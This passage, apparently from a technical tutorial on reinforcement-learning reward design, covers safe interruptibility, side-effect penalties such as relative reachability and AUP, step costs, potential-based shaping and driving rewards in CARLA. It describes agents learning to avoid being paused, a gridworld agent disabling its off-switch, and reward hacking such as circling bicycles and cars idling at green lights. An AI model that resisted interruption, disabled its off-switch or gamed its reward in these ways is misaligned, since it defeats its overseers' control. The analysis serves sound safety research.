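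One term in a learner's update rule can determine whether it has this property. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value Q(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* in state *s*. After receiving reward *r* and arriving in state *s*′, it moves its estimate towards *r* + γ·max Q(*s*′, *a*′), where the maximum is over every action *a*′ available there. If an operator then forces the robot to stand still, the update still uses the value of the best action, so the path that led there keeps its value. Sarsa, another algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent took next. A forced stop therefore lowers the value of the path that led to it, and the robot learns to avoid places where people stop it.

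Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. An agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.8, or move to the other and earn 1 at every step, for a total of 2 if nobody interferes. If an operator interrupts it in the second state at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. An agent that counts interruptions as part of the task therefore stays, while a safely interruptible one learns to move. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, though Sarsa can be made so with a small change, updating as if the agent had chosen its next action from its own policy.

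In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) summarises the idea roughly as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. The paused robot's 50 points of step cost would then not lower its estimate of the route on which the operator stopped it.

The agent has to keep exploring while it learns, so early in training it must sometimes ignore the button when the operator tries to interrupt it. In one schedule proved sufficient, the chance of ignoring it in a given state can be one over the square root of the number of visits, which is still 10% after 100 visits. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, and for Q-learning it assumes a finite set of states that the agent can keep revisiting.

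If the designer represents the stop order as a state in which no action moves the agent, Q-learning would learn to avoid that state like any other trap, because even the best action there has a low value.

Orseau and Armstrong do not know whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. They also say that scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m., may need a completely different solution. The agent should accept such a shutdown but prepare for it, perhaps by finishing a delivery first. It cannot prepare if it learns as though interruptions never happen.

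### Side-effect penalties that start from doing nothing

Some reward functions favour inaction by design. Many side-effect penalties measure disruption relative to what would have happened had the agent done nothing, known as the inaction baseline. If an agent with such a penalty stalls, the designer should check that penalty before adding another to counteract it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β·*d*(*s*; *s*′) from the task reward. Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures the difference between them and β is the penalty's weight. Their measure, relative reachability, is

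*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*n*) Σ_*y* max(R(*s*′; *y*) − R(*s*; *y*), 0),

where *n* is the number of states and the sum runs over every state *y*. R(*x*; *y*) says how easily the agent can get from *x* to *y*. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if *y* is out of reach. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so it raises the penalty, and breaking a hundred vases raises it further.

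Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachability with the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent the reward

R(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σ_*i* |Q_*i*(*s*, *a*) − Q_*i*(*s*, no-op)| / Σ_*i* Q_*i*(*s*, no-op).

The no-op is the action of doing nothing, and Q_*i*(*s*, *a*) is the best return the agent could still get on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a*. The weight λ plays the same role as β. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty on a similar scale across environments. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses.

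When *a* is the no-op, every term in AUP's first sum is Q_*i*(*s*, no-op) − Q_*i*(*s*, no-op), which is zero. The differences in relative reachability are also all zero after a no-op if the baseline is the state that would have resulted had the agent skipped only its last action, because that baseline is then the same as the current state. Doing nothing therefore carries no penalty in any state, however large the penalty's weight.

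### When the weight makes idling optimal

Let G be a policy's total task reward and D its total penalty before weighting, so that with penalty weight λ it scores G − λD. If idling earns no task reward, it scores zero, so a policy with a positive D beats it only when λ is less than G/D. With finitely many policies, idling beats every policy that causes any measured change once λ exceeds the largest G/D. Only a policy that earns reward with no penalty beats idling at every weight. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, similarly prove that with a penalty modelled on AUP, the agent always takes the baseline action whenever the weight exceeds some finite value.

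In the experiments by Turner and colleagues, this threshold is λ = 1. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can pursue none of the auxiliary goals. Every Q_*i* therefore falls to zero, the two sums in the penalty become equal, and the reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. The agent gains 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67, but it never finishes when λ is above 1.

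One proposal is to lower the weight λ until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. This is sensible if some weight allows useful work without the side effect. But to know that the search has reached such a weight, the designer still has to check what the agent does when it starts to act.

A step penalty could also end such a stall. Suppose λ is 1.2, the goal is 5 steps away, an episode lasts at most 20 steps and moving incurs no side-effect penalty. Reaching the goal scores −0.2 and idling scores 0. With a penalty of 0.02 per step, reaching the goal scores −0.3 and idling scores −0.4, so the agent heads for the goal. Lowering λ to 0.8 would have the same effect, with scores of 0.2 and 0, but it would also reduce the penalty for every side effect. The step penalty leaves λ unchanged, but it gives the agent a reason to hurry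 and brings back the incentive to avoid being paused. If the only problem is that λ is too high, lowering it is the more direct fix.

### What the gridworld experiments found

Turner and colleagues tested these ideas in five gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares. The agent earned 1 for completing its task. They also kept a performance score, hidden from the agent, and subtracted 2 from it if the agent caused a particular side effect. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner for good, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a moving pallet that the agent should have left alone. For AUP, they generated 30 auxiliary goals at random, although five were enough.

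| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side-effect penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
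| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, learned without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

In the off-switch world the agent could not both accept shutdown and reach its goal, so the best result was an unfinished task. Model-free AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values it also stopped finishing tasks in general. A designer who lowered λ enough to make the agent useful would also have led it to disable its off-switch.

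It failed because it compared outcomes only one step ahead. With a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996, disabling the switch is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty therefore measures a difference of 1 when the full effect is 250. The planning version avoided this by simulating a run of no-ops after each action and comparing the results at the end.

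Krakovna and colleagues ran similar tests with 20 random seeds for each design. They tried eight values of the weight β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the highest average performance on a measure the agent could not see. Their results therefore show how well each design can do at its best weight, but not that a designer without such a measure could find that weight.

### Choosing the baseline

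The starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was when the agent began, which can give the agent a reason to interfere with changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the penalty rises. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility removed the dish and scored 0, where 1 is the best possible score. An agent with no side-effect penalty scored 0.8.

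The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent no longer gains by interfering. But the agent may undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. In another test, the agent got a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalised at every later step that the vase is intact, even if it just stands still. With discounted relative reachability, the agent collected its reward, put the vase back on the belt and scored 0.

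The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing from the current state, so earlier changes become part of the baseline. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase and has no reason to put it back. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline did well in both the sushi and vase tests. The stepwise baseline, too, needs a simulated run of no-ops to catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking some time after the agent puts it on a belt.

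Removing every incentive to offset goes too far, however. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and simulated no-ops, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. The inaction baseline would reward closing the door, but also putting the rescued vase back on the belt.

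One proposal is to use the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task remains complete, so that it does not undo the result. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no finished state to reward, and that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other side effects. The agent would also have a reason to avoid shutdown, since shutdown would end the reward, just as a step penalty that keeps accruing during a pause gives the robot a reason to avoid being paused.

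### When doing nothing causes harm

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless, which is not true on a motorway. Lindner and colleagues point out that measuring from the start of the episode does not help if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed, because the car is already moving in the starting state.

When the baseline is unsafe, the agent can also cause harm without being penalised. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where a no-op at any moment leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define one that works for every task.

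A baseline can also fail where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. Lindner and colleagues argue that if moving around changes many details of the world, the penalty will be high for almost everything the agent does. The agent will then do nothing unless λ is small, and a small λ may allow real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent can trace more consequences to its own actions. Describing the world in less detail helps only partly, because some changes, such as different weather, remain visible. In these cases the penalty does not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, and neither changing its weight nor adding a step cost can fix that.

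## Choosing the form of the incentive

After deciding which inaction to penalise, the designer must choose what the incentive measures. It can measure time, speed, distance or finished work, and each measure gives the agent a different way to score well without doing its task.

If the reward has no term for progress, the agent again has an incentive to freeze. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training simulated cars, discusses an earlier reward by Lu and colleagues that penalised collisions and leaving the road but had no term for progress. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward would be never to move. The car learned to drive only because its designers also trained it to imitate recorded driving, and because replayed traffic, which does not react to the car, runs into it if it stands still.

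The table lists six common forms of incentive. Here *v* is the agent's speed, *v** is a target speed and *d* is the distance to the goal. The designer sets *w*, *k* and *N*, which are positive numbers.

| Form | Formula | What it makes attractive | Loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost | −*w* at every step until the episode ends | Ending the episode soon | A crash also ends the episode |
| Idle penalty | −*w* while *v* is below a threshold | Staying in motion | Creeping, circling or pacing |
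| Speed-shortfall penalty | −*k* · max(0, *v** − *v*) | Travelling at the target speed | Speeding in the wrong direction, or staying where the target is zero |
| Distance reward | *k* · (*d* before − *d* after) | Getting nearer to the goal | Oscillating if retreats are free, or stopping just short |
| Route-completion reward | Share of the route covered in this step | Finishing the route | Taking risks when little of the route is left |
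| Time-out | The episode ends after *N* idle steps | Moving before the timer runs out | Brief movements that restart the timer |

### Charging for time or stillness

A step penalty is the same whether the agent moves or stays still, so it affects how the two options rank only through the length of the episode. The robot at the kerb would lose 5*w* by crossing at once (slightly less if a collision cut the crossing short), 15*w* by waiting for a better gap and 50*w* by staying put. A large enough *w* would get it moving, but would also make an early collision less bad compared with a long wait. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related problem during training. If every step earns the same reward, including the one that reaches the goal, a learner may concentrate on ending the episode in any way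 it has already found.

An idle penalty gives the agent no reason to end the episode early, because the agent can avoid the penalty by moving. But the penalty does not depend on where the agent goes. The robot at the kerb could score 0 by pacing up and down the pavement, while crossing would still score −10.2 or −2.12, so it would pace and make no deliveries.

A time-out adds no penalty. The agent loses only the reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode, and the expected reward for the robot at the kerb is zero. If there is also a per-step penalty, a time-out benefits an idle agent by ending it. Jaeger and colleagues ended an episode if the car stayed at or below 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds, which leaves the same loophole as a grace period. They also tried giving the time remaining to the part of the network that estimates future reward, but not to the part that chooses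 actions. This made little difference to the driving.

### Paying for the right speed

A speed-shortfall penalty needs a target speed, and the target has to fall to zero wherever the agent should stop. Some driving rewards turn the penalty into a payment for matching the target. When Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt Think2Drive, an earlier driving agent, they included the term

1 − |*v* − *v**| / 7.5.

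On a clear road, *v** is 80% of the speed limit, and it falls to zero as the car approaches a red light, an uncleared stop sign or another vehicle on its route. A car stopped at a red light therefore earns the full 1 at every step.

Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h, so the target speed on a clear road is 11.1 m/s, and a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 10. At ten steps per second, a car that stays at the line for the whole cycle earns 300 during the red light and loses 48 during the green, so this term totals 252. A perfect driver would earn 400 in the same time. But a car that crashes after 20 seconds would earn at most 200, so early in training the car does better by staying stopped when the light is green.

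Jaeger and colleagues saw this behaviour in Roach, a popular learning agent for the CARLA driving simulator. Its reward sums several terms, including speed, position and orientation. After about 2 million training samples, a Roach car was waiting at green lights. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and a car that waits for the next red has no risk of a collision. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down when approaching a green light, in one example from 4 m/s to 3 m/s. The researchers presume that slowing down raised the chance of meeting the next red.

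Replacing the reward with a penalty term that never rises above zero would mean that cars no longer gain reward at red lights. But a car could still wait there without being penalised, so one that predicted a crash elsewhere would still have a reason to stay.

### Paying for each approach

Distance rewards have a well-known loophole. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 m around its starting point, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the university slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Every lap earned a reward because part of it brought the agent closer to the goal.

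The slides also show that a step penalty does not necessarily fix this. In an example without discounting, the agent loses 1 for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The designer then adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward therefore earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If it can do this for long enough, it will earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

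*Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation with Perceived Risk* (Anas, Ong and Malik, 2023) used a similar reward with a larger step cost. A small wheeled robot earned +1 for each step that brought it closer to the goal and another +1 for each step that left it facing the goal more directly. It lost nothing for moving or turning away. With these two terms alone, the robot could have earned reward indefinitely by repeatedly approaching and retreating. The team subtracted 2 at every step to stop it from oscillating around the goal.

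A smaller step cost might have left a loophole. The robot earned the same +1 for moving forward a millimetre as for a full step, so it could creep forward for many steps and then return to where it started in a few fast ones. This could be profitable even if the step cost made moving back and forth at a constant speed unprofitable. With a step cost of 2, no step can have a positive total reward unless the robot reaches the goal or a waypoint.

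The step penalty also makes collisions relatively less bad. In this design, the penalty for a collision was 200. If γ is 0.99, the total discounted penalty for standing still for ever is 2/(1 − 0.99), which is also 200, so a robot that could neither advance nor reach a waypoint would do equally well by crashing at once. In practice, the robot reached its goal in every test with 20 moving obstacles. The experiments varied what the robot knew about collision risk but not the step penalty, so they don't show how much the step penalty contributed.

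### Making retreats cost as much as approaches earn

A signed distance reward prevents an agent from accumulating reward by oscillating, without needing a penalty for each step. *DenseCAvoid* (Sathyamoorthy, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a system for navigating crowds, used 2.5 × (*d* before − *d* after), where *d* is the distance to the goal. Over a path, these rewards sum to 2.5 × (*d* at the start − *d* at the end), so a robot that approaches the goal and then retreats to its starting point receives a total of zero.

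Discounting leaves a small remainder because each retreat comes later than the approach it cancels. Suppose a robot alternates forever between approaching and retreating, with γ = 0.99. If it earns 1 for each approach and loses nothing for each retreat, its discounted total is about 50. If it also loses 1 for each retreat, the total is about 0.5.

The signed reward still rewards partial progress. A robot that starts 10 m away and stops 1 m short keeps 22.5 of the 25 available for distance, though it misses the reward of 20 for reaching the goal. DenseCAvoid's waypoints could create another loophole, because its published formula replaces the distance reward with a reward of 10 whenever the robot is within 0.2 m of a waypoint. Unless the waypoint expires when the robot reaches it, the robot could stay there and receive 10 at every step.

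A distance reward also doesn't solve the forecasting problems that make robots freeze. In a test designed to provoke freezing, DenseCAvoid froze every time an obstacle was less than 1 m away. Between 1 m and 1.5 m, it froze in 5% of trials, compared with 33% and 53% for two versions without pedestrian forecasts. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues attribute the improvement to the forecasts.

### Potential-based shaping

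Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that guides a learner without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which gives every state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives an extra reward

F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

If Φ is minus the distance, this is almost the signed distance reward. The difference is the γ in front of the new potential, which makes the cancellation exact when the designer discounts rewards. Over an episode that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_T, the discounted total is

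[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_(T−1))]

= γ^T Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

This sum telescopes because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. This term depends on the agent's starting state, not on its actions, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

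The policy-invariance theorem states that a policy is optimal with the extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Klassen gives a short proof. Let Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[R + γ max Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

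Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(*s*′) inside the expectation, gives

Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = E[R + F + γ max(Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − Φ(*s*′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the extra reward, so the new optimal values are Q* − Φ. In any state, Φ(*s*) is the same for every action, so subtracting it does not change which action is best. The value of every other policy shifts by the same amount, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

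Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the designer makes no assumptions about the task's rewards or transitions, only extra rewards of this form are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of online notes, points out that their proof relies on a condition on the task's dynamics. It also traces the forward result to work by Porteus in 1975.

### The end of the episode

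The theorem depends on the final potential being zero. Müller and Kudenko stress that this applies to every terminal state and to the last state of an episode cut short by a time limit. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) restores the guarantee by setting the potential to zero at the last step.

Suppose a robot starts 10 m from its goal, Φ is minus the distance to the goal in metres, and there is no discounting. If the robot drives 9 m and then stands still until the time limit, it collects 9 in shaping rewards. A robot that never moves collects 0, so the shaping rewards favour stopping just short of the goal over not moving. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, the last step adds 1 for the first robot and 10 for the second, so both finish with 10.

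The same calculation explains how a step cost works. Suppose Φ has the same value, *w*/(1 − γ), in every state. The shaping reward is then −*w* at every step, which is a step cost. In a task that never ends, a step cost therefore doesn't change the ranking of policies, because every policy incurs it at every step. In an episodic task, the constant potential would have to drop to zero at the end, which would add a final penalty of *w*/(1 − γ). An ordinary step cost omits that penalty, so the agent gains by finishing early. Müller and Kudenko make the same point about any constant added to every reward.

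### What shaping can do for an idle agent

Potential-based shaping cannot make the robot cross the road. It adds the same amount to the return of all three of the robot's policies, so never crossing remains the best. As Müller and Kudenko put it, the incentive to reach a goal has to come from the original reward. If that reward ranks idleness highest, the designer should choose a form of incentive that can change the ranking.

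Shaping is more useful when a better policy exists and the learner has not found it. It has the same effect as raising the learner's initial value estimates by the potential Φ, which makes promising states look attractive before the learner has visited them. For a task with several stages, the potential can reflect how much work remains. In one example Klassen presents, an agent must collect numbered flags in order, and its potential rises with each flag.

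Even a perfect shaping potential may not be enough for an agent to learn quickly. In a 25-by-25 gridworld, Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal value of each state as its potential. Agents whose value estimates started at −1 or 1 had still not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. An agent that started at 0 improved quickly but took much longer to become stable, and starting at 0.01 avoided this delay.

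Individual shaping rewards can also look wrong. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal, γ is 0.99 and the robot stands 10 units away. At every step it receives

0.99 × (−10) − (−10) = +0.1.

The extra reward does not change how moving ranks against standing still, even though the robot receives some of it for doing nothing. If the robot stands still for ever, it receives 0.1 per step, which has a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10. If it instead moves one unit closer at each step, it receives 1.09 for the first step, 1.08 for the second and so on until it arrives, and these larger rewards also have a discounted total of 10. In a 50-step episode, an idle robot collects about 3.9 over the first 49 steps and the remaining 6.1 when the final potential becomes zero.

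These shaping rewards can still mislead a learner that has not yet seen how they add up. An agent 10 units from the goal receives a positive shaping reward even if it retreats slightly, by less than about 0.1 units. The designer could add 10 to the potential of every non-terminal state so that standing still at the starting point earns no shaping reward, but very small advances nearer the goal would then earn negative ones. Müller and Kudenko show that a continuous potential cannot in general reward every advance and penalise every retreat.

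Revising the potential during training also creates complications. A later result extends the theorem to potentials that change over time, but the rewards still have to cancel. If a system stores old experiences and learns from them again, some of its shaping rewards may come from an out-of-date potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, examines when the guarantees still hold under this reuse and other features of modern training, such as automatic rescaling of rewards. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful applications in robotics have used simpler shaping rewards without the guarantee, which leaves designers to check for loops the agent could repeat to collect reward.

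### Paying for the finished route

Jaeger and colleagues replaced Roach's sum of driving terms with a reward based almost entirely on completing a route. At each step, their car receives

*r* = RC × Π*p* − T.

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes during that step, so the RC values add up to at most 100. Π*p* is the product of several soft penalty factors between 0 and 1, which reduce the reward for progress while the car breaks lesser rules. For example, one factor falls from 1 to 0 as the car's speed rises from the limit to 8 km/h above it. Another drops to 0.5 if a one-second forecast predicts a collision. A factor of 0 removes the reward for progress entirely while the car is on the pavement or in an oncoming lane.

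More serious infractions end the episode, and the car loses the rest of the route. In CARLA, these are collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or a stop sign, straying more than 30 m from the route, and the 90-second time-out. T is an additional terminal penalty of 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the others.

A stationary car earns nothing under this reward, so it cannot build up a score at red lights. It also has no reason to run the light, because doing so ends the episode. This avoids the problem with the robot at the crossing, which crossed on red to escape a step cost. Jaeger and colleagues did not add a reward for speed, because discounting already makes progress worth more the sooner it comes.

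They warn that T must be small enough that an agent early in training isn't penalised for starting to drive. With T at 1, a beginner that covers 2% of its route without breaking a lesser rule and then crashes scores 1, while standing still scores 0. With T at 50, the same attempt would score −48, so a beginner that always crashed before halfway would do better by not moving.

### Roach and CaRL compared

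Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards in CARLA on 36 routes of 1–2 km with staged hazards. Their measure was the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. Both agents learned with PPO, an algorithm that updates an agent's policy from groups of samples called mini-batches. Each score is the average of five training runs.

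| Reward | Mini-batches of 256 | Mini-batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the smaller mini-batches, CaRL's reward did worse, probably because it provides little guidance on how to drive. With the larger ones, the Roach agent stood still on many routes, which earned it good position and orientation rewards but poor speed rewards. By the end of training it had started to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that large mini-batches smooth out the random variation that might otherwise move a learner away from a policy of standing still.

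A later version of the CaRL agent had further changes, including a wider view of the road. It scored 31 when trained on 10 million samples with mini-batches of 1,024, and 64 with 300 million samples and mini-batches of 16,384. Roach with its original training settings scored 22 on the same benchmark, but the gap between 22 and 64 reflects the extra data and the other changes as well as the reward. The comparison in the table is better evidence about the reward itself. A rule-based planner with extra information about the hazards scored 73, although CaRL drove 31% faster on average.

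### Where the route reward falls short

Rewarding only progress along the route caused problems in another simulator, nuPlan. Its scenes last 15 seconds, and a car that has already finished its route has no more reward to lose. Jaeger and colleagues found that the cars drove aggressively to make short-term progress and gave less priority to avoiding collisions. They therefore cut the route reward to 40% of its former value and added a survival bonus of up to 60 points, spread evenly over the scene. A car that collides now always loses the rest of the bonus, but a car that stands safely still for the whole scene collects 60 points out of 100.

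For nuPlan they also tested a reward that added up separate terms for progress, speed, comfort and time to collision, as the simulator's own score does. Together with twice as much training data, this raised the score in replayed traffic from 91.3 to 93.9. A stationary car does well on every term except progress, but cars in nuPlan start at the speed of a human driver, and replayed traffic can hit a car that stops, so agents soon learned not to stand still. In preliminary experiments in CARLA, the same kind of reward made performance worse because the cars got stuck standing still. The risk of freezing therefore depends on how episodes start and how the traffic behaves, as well as on the reward.

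CaRL's reward also penalises collisions much less than the kerb robot's reward did. In a collision, the car loses at most the reward for the rest of its route plus 1, so the loss is small near the end. Suppose the robot earned 2 for each fifth of the road it crossed and lost only 0.1 in a collision, with γ = 0.99. If collisions happened before it made any progress, crossing at once would score about 9.6, waiting for a better gap about 8.8 and staying put 0. The robot would cross at once and have 20 collisions per thousand attempts, compared with 12 if it waited. A designer who had chosen a failure penalty of 1,000 to reflect the harm of a collision would need to keep that penalty and find another way to make crossing worthwhile.

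## Setting the size of the penalty

With a reward of 10 for crossing and a failure penalty of 1,000, the robot at the kerb does best by staying there. A designer can get it moving without changing either number by adding a penalty for each time step, but the larger that penalty, the more danger the robot will accept to avoid it.

### Three policies and a step cost

With a penalty of *w* per step, and ignoring the few steps that an early collision would save, never crossing scores −50*w*, waiting for the better gap and then crossing scores −2.12 − 15*w*, and crossing now scores −10.2 − 5*w*. Waiting beats never crossing when *w* exceeds about 0.061, and crossing now beats waiting when *w* exceeds 0.808.

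| Step cost | Best policy | Collisions per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.061 | Never cross | 0 |
| 0.061 to 0.808 | Wait for a better gap, then cross | 12 |
| Above 0.808 | Cross now | 20 |

The robot behaves the same way throughout the middle range, so raising *w* from 0.1 to 0.7 has no effect on this road. When *w* is above 0.808, the robot arrives ten steps sooner but has eight more collisions per thousand attempts, even though the designer has not changed the failure penalty.

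Much larger step penalties make a collision attractive in itself, because it ends the episode. If the robot steps straight in front of a car, it scores −1,000 − *w*. That beats staying put when *w* is above about 20.4, and it beats crossing now when *w* is above about 247. As long as the robot can cross, setting *w* just above 20.4 does no harm, because crossing scores far better than waiting or colliding. But if roadworks close the crossing and the robot can only wait out the episode or step into traffic, stepping into traffic scores higher whenever *w* is above about 20.4.

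The right step cost may differ from road to road. If the better gap came after 35 steps instead of 10, the robot would wait for it only if *w* were between 0.212 and 0.231. If the gap came after 40 steps, no step cost would make the robot wait for it. With *w* below about 0.227 the robot would never cross, and with *w* above that it would cross at once.

Raising the reward for crossing avoids this problem. With no step cost, any reward above about 12.1 makes the robot wait for the gap and then cross. Without discounting, no reward for crossing would make the robot prefer the riskier gap, because a larger reward also gives it more to lose in a collision. A step cost makes more sense when delay does harm, for example when someone is waiting for the delivery.

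### How much risk the agent will accept

The same comparison works for any agent that can either act or do nothing. Let *S* be the reward for success, *F* the failure penalty and *p* the probability of an accident. If acting takes *k* steps and doing nothing lasts *N* steps, acting scores (1 − *p*)*S* − *pF* − *kw*, and doing nothing scores −*Nw*. The two are equal when

*p* = (*S* + (*N* − *k*)*w*) / (*S* + *F*).

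The indifference point is the accident probability at which acting and doing nothing have the same expected reward. The agent acts if the risk is lower and stays put if it is higher. A step cost raises the indifference point whenever acting ends the episode sooner than idling would. For a five-step crossing, the robot's indifference point rises as follows.

| Step cost | Highest accident probability accepted | Successful crossings per collision at that probability |
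|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0099 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 0.032 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.054 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.2 |

A designer can also use the formula to calculate *w* from the highest acceptable collision probability. If that probability is 0.015 for a five-step crossing, *w* should be (0.015 × 1,010 − 10)/45, or about 0.114. At this value, the robot waits for the better gap. A designer who instead raises *w* until the robot moves is also choosing an accident rate, probably without calculating it.

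When the agent chooses between two ways of acting, it will accept up to *w*/(*S* + *F*) in extra accident probability to save one step. With *w* at 0.5, this is about 0.0005, so the robot treats a collision as being as bad as 2,020 steps of delay. If a step lasts one second, that is about 34 minutes. People who know nothing about reinforcement learning can judge whether that trade is acceptable.

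In an episode with a time limit, the pressure to cross is strongest at the start. Penalties for past steps do not affect the robot's choice, because it cannot undo them. With *w* at 0.5, it accepts a collision probability of up to 0.032 when 50 steps remain, but only 0.012 when ten remain. If it can observe the time, it will refuse a crossing with a risk of 0.02 when 25 steps remain, although it would have accepted the same crossing at the start.

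### Discounting limits the pressure

Without a time limit or discounting, the cost of standing still grows for ever, so even a tiny step cost eventually outweighs any failure penalty. Discounting puts a ceiling on it. The total for standing still for ever is

*w* + γ*w* + γ²*w* + … = *w*/(1 − γ),

which is 100*w* when γ is 0.99. About half of that total comes from the first 69 steps.

If every action has an expected loss above this ceiling, the agent never moves. Suppose *w* is 0.05, which makes the ceiling 5, and the robot can only stay put or cross now. Crossing has an expected loss of almost 10, so the robot would stay on the kerb for ever.

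If the failure penalty is larger than *w*/(1 − γ), the agent cannot gain by causing an accident just to end the step penalty. This holds whenever the accident happens, because discounting shrinks the failure penalty and the remaining step penalties by the same factor. With a failure penalty of 1,000 and γ at 0.99, *w* must be below about 10.

Designers often choose γ to help the agent learn, without considering risk. But raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the ceiling to 200*w*. If *w* is above about 5, the agent then scores better by deliberately causing an accident than by standing still for ever. A designer who changes γ should therefore recalculate the indifference point.

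### Weights in two driving systems

*Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021) presents LeTS-Drive, a planner for driving a simulated car through dense, unregulated city traffic. At each step, it uses neural networks to guide a search through possible futures. The car has a top speed of 6 m/s. At speed *v*, it receives a penalty of 4(6 − *v*)/6 per step, which is 4 when it stands still and zero at top speed. The penalty for a collision is 1,000(*v*² + 0.5), or 36,500 at top speed.

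Without discounting, the penalty for one top-speed collision therefore equals that for 9,125 steps of standing still. At the planner's three decisions a second, that is about 51 minutes, while an episode lasts only a few minutes. Discounting would widen the gap. With γ at 0.99, the total penalty for standing still for ever would be 400, about 1% of the penalty for a top-speed collision. The two penalties would be equal only if γ were about 0.9999.

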